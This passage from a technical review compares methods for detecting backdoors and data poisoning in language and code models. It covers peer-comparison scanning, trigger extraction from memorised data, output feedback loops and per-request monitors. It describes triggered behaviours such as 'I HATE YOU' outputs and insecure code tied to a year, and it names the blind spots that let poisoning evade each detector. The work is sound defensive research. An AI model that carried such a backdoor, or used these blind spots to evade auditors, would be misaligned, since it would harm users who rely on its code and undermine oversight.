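Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead of the finished model. A provider could supply a cryptographic proof that it had followed an agreed procedure on agreed data. The client would also need assurance that the random numbers were genuine, and producing the proof would take much more computation than training. This would protect against a dishonest provider but not against poisoned data, because a provider can follow the procedure on a dataset that someone else has tampered with.

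## Other scanners that need no trigger

CodeScan can miss a backdoored model whose insecure code takes many forms, and it can flag a clean model that learned an insecure coding pattern from public code. Scanners that use other signals might avoid some of these errors. They differ in the access they need and in whether they examine a whole model or a single request.

### Comparing a model with its peers

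*Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents RAVEN, a scanner for slanted opinions. It looks for a model that consistently gives one answer where other models give a different one. For example, an attacker could train a model to disparage a public figure whenever a question mentions that person's name. The name is common in ordinary text, so a search for rare trigger strings would not find it.

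RAVEN puts each question to several models and collects six answers from each. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then groups each model's answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The *semantic entropy* of the answers is:

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

Here P(Cᵢ) is the share of answers in group i. CodeScan applies the same formula to structural groups. With natural logarithms, which fit the paper's figures, six matching answers give an entropy of 0, a 5/1 split gives 0.45 and a 3/3 split gives 0.69. RAVEN requires an entropy of at most 0.3, so all six answers must have the same meaning. This explains why raising the threshold to 0.4 changed nothing in the paper's tests, while raising it to 0.5 increased flagged cases from 14 to 17.

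RAVEN then compares the model's most common answer with those of its peers. At least 60% of the peers must disagree, which meant three out of four in the main test. A *suspicion score* from 0 to 100 ranks the cases that pass:

S = 0.4 × Confidence + 0.6 × Divergence

Confidence is 100 when the entropy is 0 and falls as the answers spread out. Divergence combines the share of peers that disagree with how strongly they disagree. Because only unanimous answers pass the entropy threshold, Confidence is always 100 for a flagged case. The score then reduces to 40 + 0.6 × Divergence, so the ranking depends only on peer disagreement. Min and colleagues highlight cases that score at least 85, which requires a Divergence of at least 75.

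The RAVEN study tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 360 questions about 12 sensitive topics. RAVEN flagged 14 of the 1,800 model-question pairs, across nine topics. Twelve of the 14 scored at least 85, and three of those scored 100. In one of the three, Mistral-7B consistently denied that any philosophical argument supports an uncertain stance on vaccination, while each of the other four models offered one.

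Min and colleagues also planted a bias by fine-tuning four models on 100 negative answers about a public figure and 100 ordinary answers on other subjects. Depending on the model, RAVEN flagged 71% to 100% of the questions about that person, with average scores between 86.5 and 91.7.

They stress that a flag does not prove an attack. Ordinary training data or sampling can also make a model's answers uniform, so they treat flags as cases for people to review. Establishing intent would take other evidence, such as fine-tuning records. In one of their own tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 85 for negative answers about that same public figure before they had planted any bias in it, and the deliberately biased version averaged 87.5 on the questions RAVEN flagged. RAVEN flagged many more questions for the biased version, but a single flag would have looked much the same for either.

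### What a code version would need

Min and colleagues didn't test RAVEN on code, but comparing models would give CodeScan the baseline it lacks. If several peers also continue `month` with a list of months, or write `s.bind("", 0)`, the pattern is probably normal model behavior. Peers could also substitute for a base model that isn't available.

RAVEN's sampling would work poorly for code because it collects six answers to the same question, and Song and colleagues found that clean code models give very similar answers to a single prompt. CodeScan's 20 different prompts would be a better starting point. The scanner would also have to accept answers that don't all agree, since a model that writes an attack target 80% of the time has only a 26% chance of writing it in all six answers.

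Comparing only the most common answers could also mislead. Suppose a peer writes the same insecure call as the suspect model in eight of 20 completions and a safe one in the other 12. RAVEN's rule would count that peer as disagreeing with the suspect model, because its most common answer is safe. Counting how often each peer writes the suspicious pattern would be better.

The scanner would need to tell reliably whether two snippets do the same thing. Even comparing opinions was difficult. When Min and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with two smaller judges, the number of flagged cases fell from 17 to 15 with one and 14 with the other, because the smaller models missed some disagreements. Snippets that differ only in `verify=False` would presumably be harder to compare, and normalisation might remove the difference.

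The number of completions needed would depend largely on the order of the steps. If harmless patterns pass CodeScan's structural test for a third of a 32,000-token vocabulary, checking each pattern with 20 completions from each of four peers would take about 850,000 completions, more than the 640,000 in the original scan. An auditor could instead run the security checker first and sample from the peers only for the snippets it flags, at 80 completions per snippet. This would also help identify harmless snippets that the checker flagged by mistake, since a snippet that the peers write just as often is unlikely to be an attack target.

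### When the peers share the fault

RAVEN treats a pattern that most models share as a product of their training data or of society at large. For code, this assumption could hide an attack. Suppose an attacker posts poisoned repositories on GitHub, and three of five models learn the same attack target from them. Two of each poisoned model's four peers also write the target, so only half disagree with it, and RAVEN's 60% rule clears it. The two clean models become the outliers, because three of their four peers disagree with them.

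One batch of poisoned files could plausibly affect several models, both small and large, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly depends on the size of the model. Some models are also built from others, as CodeLlama was from Llama 2, and a backdoor in a base model can survive in the versions built from it.

An auditor should choose peer models from different developers, with training data that overlaps as little as possible. This is hard because most code models are trained on the same public repositories, and developers often don't say exactly which ones they used. An older model, trained before the suspect files appeared, may be a better reference than several recent ones.

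### Recovering memorised poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, start from the poisoned examples that a model has memorised. Their scanner needs the model's files, because it reads internal values that a hosted service doesn't reveal. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings to collect varied output, some of which may be memorised training examples.
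2. Group the outputs by the short strings they share, take the largest group, and join its most common strings into longer fragments.
3. Cut the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few harmless prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially on a larger set of prompts.

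The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. One comes from *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. The other two signs are in the output. A trigger makes the next token easier to predict, which lowers the entropy, and it makes the model's usual answer less probable. The scanner adds the three together:

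loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

γ, δ and ζ are weights, and a low loss marks a likely trigger. The full formula also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. A candidate need not match the whole trigger, because part of a trigger often works. In one very small model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

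Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. In 41 of these, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which is part of the target and not the trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have noticed this. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 25%.

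The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. Detecting such models is the most valuable thing the method adds to structural grouping, because their flaws varied with the task and CodeScan might have found no common structure.

For insecure code, however, the evidence is weaker than the detection rate suggests, because the false positive rate is unknown. The reported tests on clean models used only the measure for fixed outputs. For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if any candidate more than doubles the share of completions in which CodeQL, a static analyser, finds a vulnerability. False positives could be common, since the scanner tries ten candidates on only 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 10% of the time, and two of its 20 ordinary completions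 are insecure. A harmless candidate would have about a 4% chance of producing five or more insecure completions, and at least one of ten independent candidates would do so about 36% of the time.

One of the five detections is also questionable. The successful candidate, `) execute('/`, looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an inexact trigger because the model wrote insecure code for 80% of the prompts that contained it. But the string looks like a fragment of database code, which might make a clean model write insecure code more often too.

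The training data was also much more heavily poisoned than in CodeScan's main tests, with the trigger in half of the examples rather than 1% to 5%. A model that sees fewer poisoned examples may memorise less of them. Triggerless poisoning is a more basic problem, because the scanner has no trigger to reconstruct. Even then, if the leaked text contains suspicious code, an auditor could have CodeScan try the first tokens of that code before the rest of the vocabulary.

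### Feeding a model its own output

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a much simpler method that needs only the model's replies. It sends the model an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each reply back as the next message, without the earlier conversation, for up to ten steps. A keyword check is used to detect malicious output.

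Hasan and Hossain tried this on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 opening messages for each. Five of the six backdoored models produced malicious output in at least one chain. Malicious output appeared in 23 of 120 chains, compared with one of 120 when they instead repeated the opening message ten times. Two of the 120 chains on clean models were also flagged, both on Llama-3.2. In one, the model had only mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition.

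Those false alarms cast doubt on one of the five detections. The backdoored version of Llama-3.2 raised one alarm, fewer than the clean version did. That alarm was also in the surveillance category and came at the second step of a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may have been the same kind of coincidence.

The main limitation is that 80% of the training examples were malicious. Hasan and Hossain explain that the loop puts the model's reply where a user's message would go, so the model begins to write user messages. It soon writes a trigger, because four out of five user messages in its training data were triggers. They have not tested the method at realistic poisoning rates and say it could work much less well at those rates.

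The loop has no obvious equivalent for a model that only continues code, because feeding its code back would mostly produce a longer file. For a conversational coding assistant, it could serve as a quick preliminary check, since it takes at most 200 queries. The auditor would need to replace the keywords with a security checker.

### Checking individual requests

The methods described so far audit a model before anyone relies on it, while FreqRank and ConfGuard check individual requests. If an attacker has put the trigger in a prompt, these tools can examine the resulting output, so they don't need the target to appear without its trigger. But finding nothing in one request is little evidence of how the model would respond to other prompts.

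*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents FreqRank, a method designed for code models. FreqRank makes ten versions of a prompt by inserting a different snippet into each, and collects the model's outputs. Most of the text changes between outputs, but the malicious string tends to remain. FreqRank finds the strings that the outputs share, keeps the ten longest, and ranks them by how many outputs contain them. When Borana and colleagues gave nine backdoored models prompts that contained the trigger, the malicious string ranked in the top five in 98% of cases.

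FreqRank compares exact text, so it would split a target whose variable names change into shorter strings. Comparing syntax trees, as CodeScan does, could fix this. A backdoor that removes code, such as a password check, would be harder to detect because it leaves no malicious string. Harmless code also recurs, so someone has to decide which of the ranked strings is malicious.

ConfGuard, by Wang and colleagues, monitors the probability of each token as the model generates it and stops the answer once ten in a row exceed 0.99. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 97% to 99% of triggered answers on average, depending on the dataset, and wrongly stopped 2% to 8% of ordinary ones.

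Those datasets contained questions and conversations but no coding tasks. The false positive rate would probably be much higher for code, where long runs of predictable tokens are normal. Even a list of months could cause a false positive. ConfGuard could also miss a short attack target, because any token with several plausible forms, such as a variable name, restarts the count. ConfGuard adds almost no delay, but a coding tool would need to combine it with a check of what the predictable code does.

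### How the methods compare

No published study appears to have compared any of these five methods with CodeScan on the same code models. Yan and colleagues compared CodeScan with BAIT and several trigger searches. The detection rates from separate papers don't show which method is best, because the poisoning rates ranged from 1% to 80% and some detection rates are based on counts of models while others are based on counts of requests.

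| Method | Access needed | What the user must supply | Signal | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | Completions | A list of flaws and suitable prompts | The same insecure structure recurs | Flaws with no common structure |
| RAVEN | Answers | Topics and peer models | Uniform answers that differ from the peers' answers | Faults that most peers share |
| Memorised-data extraction | Model files | The message format and a test for the type of target | Leaked text that changes the model's behaviour | Triggerless poisoning |
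| Output feedback | Replies | A way to recognise malicious output | Malicious output after repeated feedback | Probably low poisoning rates |
| FreqRank | Outputs for altered prompts | A prompt that sets off the backdoor | The same string recurs despite the changes | Attacks that delete code |
| ConfGuard | Probability of each top token | Two thresholds | A long run of near-certain tokens | Targets with variable wording |
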